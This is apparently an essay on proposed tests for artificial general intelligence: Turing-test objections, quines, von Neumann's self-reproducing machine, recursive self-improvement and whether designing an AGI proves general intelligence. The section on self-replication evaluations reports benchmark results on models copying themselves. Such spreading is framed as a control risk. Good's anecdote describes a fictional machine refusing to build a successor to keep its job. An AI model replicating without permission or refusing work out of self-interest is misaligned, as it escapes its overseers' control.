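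Better judges would pass fewer mindless programs, but, as Block notes, they might also fail an intelligent machine because they detected its "machinish" style. Block also considers asking the judges instead whether each player is as intelligent as an average human. This would make the test circular as a definition of intelligence, since the judges would need their own idea of intelligence to answer. They might also still mark a machine down for thinking in an unfamiliar way.

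### Minds that would fail

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), French accepts that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but objects that the test can detect only human intelligence. He imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its two philosophers cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify a machine as able to fly if they cannot tell it from a seagull on radar. Anything that passes can fly, but helicopters, jets, bats and beetles all fail.

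In conversation, the equivalent of the radar is what French calls subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. The judge polls a group of people in advance, gives both players the same questions and picks as the human whoever comes closer to the average answers. French's examples include:

- Word recognition: people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread", so the judge compares reaction times.
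- Invented names: how plausible, from 0 to 10, is "Flugblogs" as a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's teddy bear?
- Odd categories: how good are dry leaves as hiding places, or pens as weapons?

Some questions depend on associations that people form through experience, so an intelligent being with a different past would answer them differently and give itself away. For example, the made-up name "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because it calls up "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly". People who have played in piles of dry leaves immediately connect them with children hiding, though no definition of dry leaves mentions this. French argues that banning such questions would not help, because there is no line between them and ordinary ones. Judging a joke, a line of poetry or an advertising slogan draws on the same associations.

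French also predicted, in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as humans have. Peter Turney replied in 2001 that a simple program could give human-like answers by measuring how close together words appear across millions of pages of text. French's side of the dispute appears in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*. Language models also learn associations from text, on a vastly larger scale. Their success in short tests makes French's prediction less plausible but does not refute it, because Jones and Bergen's interrogators had no polls of human answers to compare with, and the artificial delays in the machine's replies would have hidden its reaction times.

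Some of what people know may never be written down. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter said that language models decide legal cases more like law students than judges. Judges sometimes act on political or practical considerations that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model can't learn about them from the opinions. Another participant replied that this looks like ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. French could likewise say that a being that had never seen a pile of leaves was ignorant of leaf piles but not unintelligent.

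French's objection would hold even if a machine learned every human association from text, because other intelligent beings could still lack those associations and fail. Such failures do not contradict the conversational criterion as worded, and French's islanders likewise draw no conclusion from a failure. They do rule out the reading that a system is generally intelligent only if it passes.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that the ability to engage in dialogue is necessary for AGI. Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel had written in 2007 that it was "only a sufficient, but not a necessary criterion", since general intelligence need not accurately simulate human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith reply that unless the discussion starts from human intelligence, it turns into speculative metaphysics. Pennachin and Goertzel had defined intelligence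 roughly as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Landgrebe and Smith object that this definition makes a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons intelligent, because it can reproduce in a compost heap.

The worm example shows that the definition is too broad, but not that it should require language. Landgrebe and Smith argue for that requirement partly on the grounds that language makes an AGI useful. A robot that moves goods has to understand instructions and warnings, and a machine that processes insurance claims has to understand documents. These are good reasons to want an AGI to have language, but weaker reasons to think that nothing could be generally intelligent without it.

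The two sides are also closer than they seem. Landgrebe and Smith require a machine to converse on an open-ended range of topics without the human having to make special allowances. They do not require it to pass as human, and they call Turing's test a poor criterion for AGI. A machine that conversed this way while openly being a machine would meet their requirement but fail the criterion of passing as human. They believed no machine ever would converse this way, because human dialogue varies too much for any amount of training data and leaves too much unsaid. They concluded that AGI was impossible. Language models trained on recorded text now hold conversations of this kind, so that argument against AGI no longer works.

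### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, David Danks and Leon Bergen (not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing-test trials) argued that AI already has human-level intelligence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026. They started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, with breadth across subjects and real competence in each.

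Much of their case, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for UC San Diego, is that a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a human brain or surpass human ability. They note that no individual person is perfect or masters everything either. They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The first, the "Turing-test level", consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. The four conclude that the leading language models have reached the first two levels and that this is enough to show general intelligence, because we credit people with it on much less evidence.

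This is Moor's inductive argument with more evidence. Conversation is only the lowest tier, and the higher tiers are less exposed to the deception objection because a system can't solve an olympiad problem by making a good impression. The philosopher Edward Feser is therefore a little unfair when he says in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that the whole case boils down to "a stale appeal to the Turing test", though he is right that all the evidence is behavioural.

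Feser first objects that defining intelligence by cognitive tasks is circular if a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence. He also thinks the definition is too broad because a mere simulation could satisfy it, just as defining gold as "a yellowish metal" fails to exclude pyrite. On Daily Nous, Daniel Story noted that the four define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet dismiss the demand for bodily skills as bias in favour of humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

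Feser's main argument is an analogy with stage magic. However impressive their show is, we know that the magicians Penn and Teller only simulate magic, because sleight of hand cannot produce real magic. He thinks we likewise know that computers only simulate intelligence, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. In his view, more data or better algorithms would only make the illusion more convincing.

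None of the four appears to have answered Feser. Their comment does contain the start of a reply, which is that when we judge other people "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads". One reader of Feser's blog asked him to name a task that requires intelligence and that computers will therefore never do. Another wondered how people learn what words mean, if they too have only sounds, marks and other people's behaviour to go on. This second question exposes a weakness in the analogy with magic. Sleight of hand cannot produce real magic because magic, by definition, would need something more than ordinary physical means, but the two sides dispute whether intelligence needs anything more.

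Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, offers a version of the objection that does not depend on a theory of meaning. Nobody fully knows how human minds produce their behaviour, so we can only explain it by intelligence. Engineers designed language models to predict text, and Vannacci considers that mechanism enough to explain what the models do. To establish that a system was an AGI, one would have to find behaviour that its known mechanism could not explain. No system could meet this standard, because a complete account of any physical system, including a brain, would explain all its behaviour. Vannacci also overstates what engineers know. They know what they trained the models to do, but they have no detailed account of how the finished models do it, as Leon Bergen acknowledges in Johnson's article. We do know every step by which Block's machine finds a reply,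 which is why we can be sure that the intelligence is not its own.

Marcus and his colleagues have evidence about how models reach their answers, from a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same verdict on different grounds. When the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually answered confidently anyway. Marcus and his colleagues take this as a reason to distrust behavioural tests. But the difference in confidence is itself behaviour, and a judge who knew about it could test for it by asking how sure each player was.

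## Self-replication as a test

A test of what a machine can build does not depend on how human the machine seems to a judge. The simplest such test would be self-replication. An examiner could mark it without a theory of intelligence, by checking whether the copy matches the original. However, many things without any intelligence copy themselves, and people cannot do so by thinking, even though they are intelligent.

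### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

Discussions of machines that make machines often run together four different abilities:

- Copying oneself. A bacterium does this when it divides.
- Changing one's own code. Some computer viruses rewrite their own text to escape detection, but go on doing the same thing.
- Improving oneself. An optimising compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a faster program, can process its own code and become faster.
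- Designing a different system. Engineers do this, and so do programs that search for good layouts for neural networks.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses the viruses and the compiler to illustrate two of his three levels of self-modification. The viruses are at the lowest level, where a program changes without improving. The compiler is at the middle level, where a system tunes itself but keeps the same basic method, so the gains soon run out. In his example, the compiler becomes perhaps 20% more efficient in the first round and 3% in the second, and after a few more rounds it stops improving. The highest level is recursive self-improvement, in which the system also gets better at improving. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) suggests a practical test for recursive self-improvement, which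 is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement.

Yampolskiy does not count extra hardware as recursive self-improvement, because almost any system does better with more memory or a faster processor. To qualify, a system would have to engineer a faster kind of memory rather than buy more of the existing kind. His caution still applies to systems that automatically rewrite the software around a language model. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which, with equal computing budgets, this did not consistently beat letting the model compute for longer.

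At the highest level, improving oneself and designing a different system become hard to tell apart. Yampolskiy asks what "self" refers to if a system replaces most of its code in every generation, and suggests thinking of the process as creating a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can also take place in a research organisation made up of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, without any single program having to rewrite itself.

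An AI system could also design one better successor without starting a recursive process. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) counts a revised method of improvement as recursive only if the system keeps it and uses it to produce later successors. The design criterion requires less, because the candidate would have to design only one AGI.

### How a program can print itself

A program that prints its own complete text seems impossible at first. It would have to contain a copy of the text to print, that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. The solution is to use one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as material to print. This line does the same for a human reader:

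Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys it produces the same line again. Programs that print themselves are called quines, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. In the programming language Python, 41 characters are enough:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The part in quotation marks is a template in which `%r` marks a gap and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The final command fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result.

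In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved his recursion theorem, which is about procedures that a computer can carry out to turn any program into another program. For every such procedure *f*, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like *f*(*e*), the program that *f* turns it into.

To get a quine, let *f* turn any program *x* into a program that prints the text of *x*. The theorem guarantees an *e* that behaves like *f*(*e*). Since *f*(*e*) prints the text of *e*, so does *e*. The same argument works if *f*(*x*) counts the letters in *x*, or runs *x* for a thousand steps and reports what happened. Programmers can therefore write any program as if it had access to its own full text. This means quines exist in every general-purpose programming language, and they require no intelligence.

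### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

A quine only prints text, and it needs a computer to run it. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could build another machine. He gave his answer in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited for the posthumous *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts of about a dozen kinds, such as girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld or cut. It has three components:

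- The constructor, A, reads a tape that describes a machine and builds that machine from loose parts, using up the tape.
- The copier, B, duplicates any tape without decoding it.
- The control, C, switches the other two on in the right order.

Write φ(X) for the tape that describes a machine X. The whole machine, A + B + C, starts with a tape that describes it, φ(A + B + C). First, C makes B turn the tape into three copies. Next, C makes A build a new A + B + C from one of them. Finally, C attaches another copy to the new machine and releases it, while the parent keeps the third. There are now two complete machines, and each can start again:

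(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → 2 × [(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)]

As in the quine, A decodes the description and B copies it undecoded, so the tape never has to contain a description of itself. Von Neumann explained that his argument is not circular because he first specified A, B and C to work for any machine X, and only afterwards chose A + B + C as X. Living cells likewise decode DNA to make proteins and copy it before they divide. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, notes that von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

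None of the three components can reproduce by itself, and none needs to understand anything. The constructor would follow a description of a useless machine as accurately as a description of itself.

### False passes and false fails

Bacteria, computer viruses and quines all copy themselves, but none of them has general intelligence. Any test that requires only a working copy would therefore wrongly classify them as generally intelligent.

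One response is to require more than copying. Von Neumann noticed that growing crystals count as self-reproducing under a naive definition, and suggested also requiring the ability to pass on mutations. Burks raised a similar problem in 1970, in a passage quoted in *von Neumann and Complexity*. In a grid where every cell switches on as soon as a neighbour is on, a single cell that is on "reproduces" in the cells around it. Burks proposed that a self-reproducing machine must also be a Turing machine, which means roughly that it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

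These conditions exclude crystals and single cells of a grid, but they do not make self-replication a test of intelligence. Bacteria pass on mutations, and every ordinary computer can do what Burks asked, apart from the limit on its memory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the ability to build any machine from a description is far more than self-replication needs. Requiring that ability would still not test intelligence, because somebody has to supply the description.

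A copying test also needs a rule about how much the surroundings may contribute. A computer virus, for example, copies itself using a computer that it did not build. Von Neumann saw the same difficulty in choosing the elementary parts for his machine. He warned that if the parts are as complex as whole organisms, they already have the abilities that the theory is supposed to explain.

If self-replication by intellect were the test for general intelligence, every human would wrongly fail it. A woman can have a child, but her body does this without her knowing how, and the child is not a copy of her. Nobody, however clever, can describe their own brain well enough for an engineer to build another.

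A language model is largely a file of numbers, which it can copy with a single command if it has access to the file and enough storage space. If an operator withholds that access, the model fails the self-replication test but is no less intelligent. If the model is an AGI, its copy is one too. This opens a loophole in the design criterion, because the model can produce another AGI without any skill in design.

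### The threshold of complication

*From Idea to Reality* explains that von Neumann wanted machines that could do other useful work as well as reproduce, and whose tasks could become more complex as they evolved. He began with two observations that seem equally obvious but lead to opposite conclusions. Today's organisms descend from far simpler ones, so living things must be able to produce something more complicated than themselves. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it as well as the equipment to build it, which suggests that each generation of machines should be simpler than the last.

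His solution was that a machine needs some minimum number of parts to make others that are equally or more complicated. With fewer parts, it can only make machines simpler than itself, but above the threshold the process can become "explosive". By "complication" he meant "the potentiality to do things", or how involved a machine's purposeful operations are, rather than how intricate it looks. He admitted that the concept was vague and that nobody knew how to measure it. He guessed that the minimum would be in the millions, depending on what counts as a part.

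Von Neumann showed how complication could increase by adding an arbitrary extra device, D, to the description on the tape:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

The new machine has a component, D, that its parent lacked, but the parent did not invent D, because the tape already described it. Von Neumann said that, on any reasonable view, the description of a machine is as complex as the machine. Some new information must therefore come from outside, either from an engineer who writes the description or from random changes to it. A random change to the description of A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce, but a change to the description of D can pass to later generations, and natural selection can preserve it if it is useful. Rocha therefore interprets the threshold as the minimum complexity needed for evolution by natural selection.

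Crossing this threshold does not show general intelligence, even though the design criterion also depends on whether a machine can make something at least equal to itself. Bacteria are above the threshold, and evolution produced every animal from single-celled organisms that designed nothing. Designers can also be generally intelligent while remaining below it. For thousands of years, everything human engineers designed could do far less than they could.

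Measuring complication more precisely does not solve the problem. One candidate measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. Suppose a 1,000-character program takes no input and prints the complete plans for a machine, which are a million characters long. The plans' Kolmogorov complexity is then at most 1,000 characters. By this measure, no program that runs without input can make anything appreciably more complex than itself. Yet a short learning program that starts with only the rules of chess can play millions of games against itself and produce a player that beats every human. A useful threshold would have to measure what the new machine can do, and for general intelligence this requires an anchor test.

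### An introspection threshold for language models

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, try to apply von Neumann's threshold to self-improving AI systems. They replace self-reproduction with introspection, by which they mean a system's capacity to simulate its own operation and work out what to change. Introspection in this technical sense does not imply consciousness. They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it has this capacity. They expect systems below the threshold to accumulate errors or stop making progress.

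Their construction combines three procedures. The first simulates a program for a limited number of steps, the second evaluates what the program did, and the third modifies the program's text accordingly. Together they turn any program into another, so by Kleene's theorem, there is a program that does all this to its own text. Running the modified program produces the next version, and so on.

They also prove that, within their formal model, a system that can deliberately rewrite any part of itself must contain a description of itself and machinery for decoding it, as von Neumann's machine does. If a system can change any one part while leaving the rest alone, it must be able to produce the rest unchanged, and therefore its whole text. The results depend on three assumptions:

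- Self-containment: nobody supplies the system with its own code from outside.
- Directedness: the system works out each change itself, so random mutations do not count.
- Bounded simulation: the system simulates itself for a limited number of steps, since an unlimited simulation might never end.

Self-containment excludes much ordinary software, which can read its own code from a disk. Zhang and his colleagues accept that such a system needs no internal self-description, but they consider it still dependent on outside help. More importantly for the design criterion, their theorem concerns systems that rewrite themselves, and a system can design a separate successor without having a description of itself. The engineers who built the first language models had no complete description of their own brains, so if general intelligence required introspection in this strict sense, people would not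 qualify either.

Another of their theorems states that an introspective program can turn itself into any program. In the proof, the program steps through all possible texts, accepting every change, until it reaches the one it is meant to become. Like the program that prints every possible program, it does not need to evaluate the results. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement. Their theorems therefore show which changes are possible but do not guarantee that a system will find the good ones.

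The paper contains no new experiments and gives no single number that would place a language model above or below the threshold. Zhang and his colleagues conclude from earlier studies that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning that they have only partial information about their own abilities, predict their own behaviour weakly and detect their own errors unreliably. One reason they suggest is that a language model has no established access to its own parameters while it runs, and has far too many of them to read at once. They present this as a judgement about how the models are built, not as a consequence of Kleene's theorem. Their evidence that progress is levelling off comes from studies dated 2023 to 2025, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

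An experiment with a program called STOP comes closer to showing a threshold. STOP uses a language model to improve other programs, and its makers then gave it its own code to improve. According to *Dalek*, STOP's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. The language model never changed. If this was a threshold, GPT-4 was already above it on one narrow task, but few people would call GPT-4 an AGI.

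### What evaluations of AI self-replication measured

Researchers also test whether AI systems can copy themselves, mainly because a system that spread without permission would be hard to control. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, success rates on simplified versions of the problem rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

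Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, gave eight language models five tasks each, and the models succeeded in 26 of the 40 cases (65%). They also gave each model an overall score out of 100 that reflected speed and economy as well as success. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the generally stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro both passed all five tasks, but Flash scored 53 and Pro scored 8. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed only two tasks but scored 33.

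Part of the explanation is that the overall score is a geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five task scores, so a single very low score reduces it sharply. Four scores of 50 and one of 1 have an ordinary average of 40 but a geometric mean of only 23. Gemini 2.5 Pro had two very low task scores, probably because it was slow and used too many resources. Raizada and colleagues say that their score measures the efficiency of replication, not general intelligence.

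They also cite earlier work in which more capable models got further towards replicating themselves. Success may be some evidence of general ability among language models, because the tasks require skills that are useful elsewhere. But we can only infer this if we know the candidate is a language model, since a computer virus can spread very efficiently and do nothing else.

### A self-sufficient AI population

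A model that copies itself to another computer relies on hardware and electricity it did not produce. Ajeya Cotra's milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, which she sets out in Planned Obsolescence, would require the AIs to maintain and reproduce their own chips, power supply, factories and robots with no humans left.

Even to stay switched on, the AI systems would have to use robots to repair power lines and buildings and replace worn-out machinery. To grow, they could first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for exhausted materials, protection against events such as geomagnetic storms, and eventually new science. In von Neumann's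 terms, Cotra's elementary parts are very small, because the population has to start from raw materials.

The requirement of self-sufficiency excludes computer viruses, which would stop when the power failed. The milestone is demanding because the AI population would have to reproduce modern industry. Self-sufficiency alone would not make it so, since bacteria also live on raw materials without human help. An AI population that managed this would have shown a very wide range of abilities, though not necessarily in any single system. No single person could make a modern chip starting from quartz, and the AI population might likewise consist of specialists. Reaching the milestone would therefore be much better evidence of the population's abilities than of any one member's.

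Cotra wrote in early 2026 that such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She also expected a period in which people still did a few jobs and nobody was sure whether AI could replace them. She thinks a self-sufficient population would quickly train much more capable AI systems, but she leaves this out of the definition to keep the threshold minimal. A population could therefore meet the definition by inventing new power stations and chips while still running the same AI models.

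## Whether designing an AGI is necessary or sufficient for being one

The design criterion requires a system to invent a new mind. A model could copy its own files, or an AI population could keep its own power stations running, without doing this. I. J. Good, Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky all wrote about machines that would design or improve machines, but none of them used this ability to decide which machines are generally intelligent.

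### From ultraintelligent machines to seed AI

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person, including the people who designed it. It could presumably design a better machine, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He seems to have predicted one as early as 1959, according to Open Philanthropy (2016).

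Good thus inferred skill in design from superiority at everything. Skill in design does not imply superiority at everything, just as the best javelin thrower in a decathlon may be poor at hurdles. Good's argument also assumes a machine far above the human level, so it does not imply that a machine of ordinary human ability could design another.

Good briefly discussed a machine as intelligent as a person. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building one, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He expected to get past the human level by spending more on the machine, not by having a human-level machine design its successor.

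Good also recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. This didn't worry him, since the machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Under the design criterion, however, the machine would wrongly fail, because an examiner would never see the ability it has.

Twenty years later, Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning, put self-improvement into a timetable. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, counted the Dartmouth summer meeting of 1956, where modern AI research began, as milestone A. Six more were to follow:

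- B: a general theory of problem solving.
- C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- D: a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it has read.
- E: a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was built for.
- F: a machine with roughly the capacity of the whole computer science community.
- G: a machine with many times that capacity.

He expected C and D to take five or ten years after B, and E to follow a few years later. So he thought a machine could do useful work on AI before it matched a person. Milestone C is easier than the design criterion, because a machine can improve some of its own methods without being able to design an AGI. Even so, the programs of his day had failed to reach it. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields but could not find good rules of thumb for its own operation.

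Solomonoff's forecast of explosive growth relied on a community of machines. He assumed that the price of computing power halves every four years while the community of computer scientists stays the same size, and halves faster in proportion as the community grows. If *c* is the size of the community, counting people and machines, relative to the original human one, then

halving time = 4/*c* years.

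He estimated that ten thousand human-level machines would about equal the human community. Adding them would raise *c* to 2 and cut the halving time from four years to two, while adding a single machine would raise *c* to 1.0001 and shorten the halving time by about three and a half hours. With steady spending on new machines, *c* becomes infinite in his equations after a finite time, about 11 years in his main example. He took this as a sign that the equations eventually break down, but still expected growth of at least a hundredfold. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, credit him with the first discussion of this kind of growth through AI self-improvement.

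Yudkowsky came closer to defining a kind of AI by its ability to design. On a mailing list in November 1999, Rob Harris compared "seed AI" to the evolution of life. Yudkowsky objected in *Re: AI* (1999) that he had invented the term and that it meant an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Harris asked how anyone would make a program "understand" and what Yudkowsky meant by the word, in a reply preserved in Yudkowsky's next message, *Re: seed AI*.

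The popular account in LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a program that would probably start with minimal intelligence and rewrite itself until it reached or passed the human level. Such a program could begin designing AI long before it was an AGI. Yudkowsky himself came to think that self-improvement would bring little benefit until people had built a system with substantial intelligence. In both accounts, "seed AI" refers to a way of developing AI, not a test for general intelligence.

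The people who popularised the term AGI did not define it by the ability to design another AGI either. The preface to Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* loosely describes AGI as systems with reasonable self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones. Designing an AGI would be one of many such problems.

### Whether every AGI could design one

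Alexander gives the clearest argument that design ability is necessary. With the step he leaves unstated, it is:

1. Humans can write an AGI.
2. An AGI is at least as smart as humans.
3. Anything at least as smart as humans can write whatever humans can write.
4. Therefore an AGI can write an AGI.

The word "humans" means different things in the first two lines. In the first, it means the thousands of engineers who would write an AGI together, using mathematics, chips and text that millions of other people produced. In the second, it means one person, because an AGI needs only roughly the breadth of a single human mind. An AGI could therefore match any one of those engineers and still be unable to design another AGI alone.

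The argument fails even if the word keeps one meaning throughout. If it means one person, the first line has no support, because nobody has designed an AGI alone. Even if today's language models count as AGIs, large teams designed them. If it means humanity, the second line requires an AGI to be as capable as an entire research field. Genewein and colleagues use the term "superintelligence" for a system more capable than large organisations of people, and place it well beyond AGI.

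Alexander says he is studying idealised AGIs, much as physicists study frictionless planes, so the premise may be harmless in his theorem, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether an actual machine is an AGI. The theorem also leads him to stress collaboration between AGIs.

Hall (2007) observes in *Self-improving AI* that chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. He suspects that the average human mind may also fall just short of what he calls universality, the ability to improve itself without limit. His evidence is that about 1% of people become scientists or engineers, and that research takes an IQ of around 140. This evidence is rough, and Hall warns that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate. Universality also demands more than the design criterion does, because a mind that can create its equal may not be able to keep improving forever.

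But the same doubt applies to designing one AGI. Many people struggle with mathematics or programming however hard they try. A nurse with this difficulty may still run a ward, raise children and learn Portuguese, and nobody would say that the nurse lacks general intelligence.

Hall expected machines to show the same pattern. He predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". He was too pessimistic about programming. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that was converted from one programming language to another in under two weeks with AI assistance. But a machine that fit his description would have been human-level by any ordinary standard, and it would have been excluded if the design criterion were a necessary condition.

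Writers on the forum LessWrong have concluded from cases like these that a plausible definition of general intelligence has to include the vast majority of humans. One of them used this rule to argue against calling an AI an AGI once it could replace people in more than half of all jobs, since no individual could do that many. The rule seems right if AGI means roughly the breadth of a human mind, but it applies only to definitions and other necessary conditions, not to evidence of intelligence. A Nobel Prize in physics, for example, is excellent evidence of intelligence even though hardly anyone has one.

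### Training, time and teams

A supporter of the criterion can reply that most people could design an AGI with suitable training and enough time. One reader defended the proposal about jobs in a similar way, confident of managing more than half of all human jobs, one at a time, after about three weeks of training. That is believable for working at a supermarket till or on an assembly line, but designing an AI takes longer. Hall quotes an estimate from Turing's 1950 paper that sixty programmers working at Turing's own speed might produce an intelligent program in fifty years if they never had to discard any work, which amounts to 3,000 years for one person.

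Hall wonders whether even someone without the usual limits on memory and lifespan would become too set in their ways to keep making progress. Scientific communities overcome this because they contain mavericks such as Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift when orthodox geologists rejected it.

The reply also damages the test. Nobody can observe what a bus driver would achieve after 3,000 years of study, so the examiner would have to guess. If people get credit for what they could do with unlimited time, machines should get it too, and an ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could work through every possible program. A ten-year limit would make the test usable again, but it would again exclude most people.

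The other reply is to apply the criterion to groups. Hall's favourite argument for universality is that science as a whole seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn, even though each scientist does. He concludes that AI systems would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before self-improvement could take off. One could likewise say that humanity passes the design test, or will once it builds an AGI, and that individual people pass as members of humanity.

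On this version, the group passes as a whole, which shows little about any one member, as with Ajeya Cotra's self-sufficient population. The criterion could instead pass any system able to fill a role on a team that designs an AGI. But payroll software might then qualify, since such a team uses it, so somebody has to decide which roles count. If only research roles count, most people again fail.

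What counts as an individual is also less clear for machines than for people. A developer can run thousands of copies of one model and have them work together. In an afterthought to his article, Solomonoff argued that one large machine should achieve more than a community of scientists with the same total capacity, because its parts could share everything they know, while scientists have to rely on talking. An examiner would have to say in advance whether the candidate is a single copy, a thousand copies or the whole system, and that choice could determine whether it passes.

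Dropping the claim that designing an AGI is necessary for being one is a much smaller concession than either reply requires. The design criterion, as worded, never included that claim, so its defenders only need to show that it is useful as a sufficient condition.

### Producing a mind without having one

Chalmers (2010) remarks in *The Singularity* that biological reproduction is currently the standard method of creating human-level intelligence. Parents are intelligent, but they do not use their intelligence to build a baby's brain. Their distant ancestors were single cells with no intelligence. Random variation and natural selection, which involve no mind, turned such cells into people over about four billion years.

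People are not artificial, so evolution does not meet the criterion as worded, but it still counts against the reasoning behind it. If producing a general intelligence shows that the producer has one, it should not matter whether the product is made of cells or software. A computer could also, in principle, simulate evolution until an intelligent program appeared, and that program would be artificial.

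A blind search would be simpler still. It would go through all possible programs in order of length, give each a limited time to take a test of general intelligence, and later give more time to those that had not finished. Somebody else would have written the test, and all the insight would be in it. Unlike a program that prints every program, the search would eventually pick out an AGI, if any program is one, so a rule that the designer must choose among the possibilities does not exclude it.

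This search is as impractical as Ned Block's lookup machine. Turing's estimate implies an intelligent program about a billion binary digits long. The number of programs of that length is

2^1,000,000,000,

which has about 300 million digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has only 81. As with Block's machine, the example defeats the criterion as a strict definition but hardly weakens the inference from a successful design by an actual machine.

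Evolution is a more serious counterexample because it happened, on one planet and in a limited time. Hall points out that it should have stalled at single-celled life, as early self-improving programs such as Eurisko did in their own fields. He infers that evolution has some way of narrowing its search as it builds more complex organisms. When he wrote, programs that imitate evolution had not reproduced this ability and soon stopped improving. If somebody did reproduce it, a company might one day use a program that understood nothing to evolve an AGI.

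A strict limit on computing power would make this kind of false pass less likely, though nobody knows how much an efficient version of evolution would need. The limit would not stop a script from passing. If a laboratory had worked out how to train an AGI and written down every step, including which data to collect, how to connect the network and when to stop training, a short program could produce an AGI by carrying out those steps. Like the constructor in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, the program would follow a description without having contributed to it.

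If a script only outputs an AGI design that its creators wrote, then the creators designed the AGI. According to Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), the philosopher and computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord makes a similar complaint about the Turing test, where a program's success may reflect only its creators' cunning.

Real cases would be harder to classify. A program might follow the recipe but try several settings, or a language model might find the recipe in a published paper, correct two errors and replace one component. Human engineers often work like this, so a criterion that ruled out borrowing would exclude them too.

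Good faced the same difficulty with chess. A program could beat a grandmaster with a trap stored in its memory, which he called "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, so that memorised openings would be useless but the general principles of play would still apply. An examiner could similarly ask for an AGI that runs on unfamiliar hardware, or forbid a component that all the published recipes rely on. A competent designer might adapt to such changes, but a system following a script would fail.

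### A specialist in AI design

Changing the task would not reveal the narrowness of a system that was brilliant at designing AI but could do nothing else. Suppose a system could invent new kinds of neural network and predict how well they would learn, but could not follow a story or plan a journey. If it designed an AGI, it would meet the design criterion without being an AGI itself, just as chess programs met an earlier criterion without having general intelligence.

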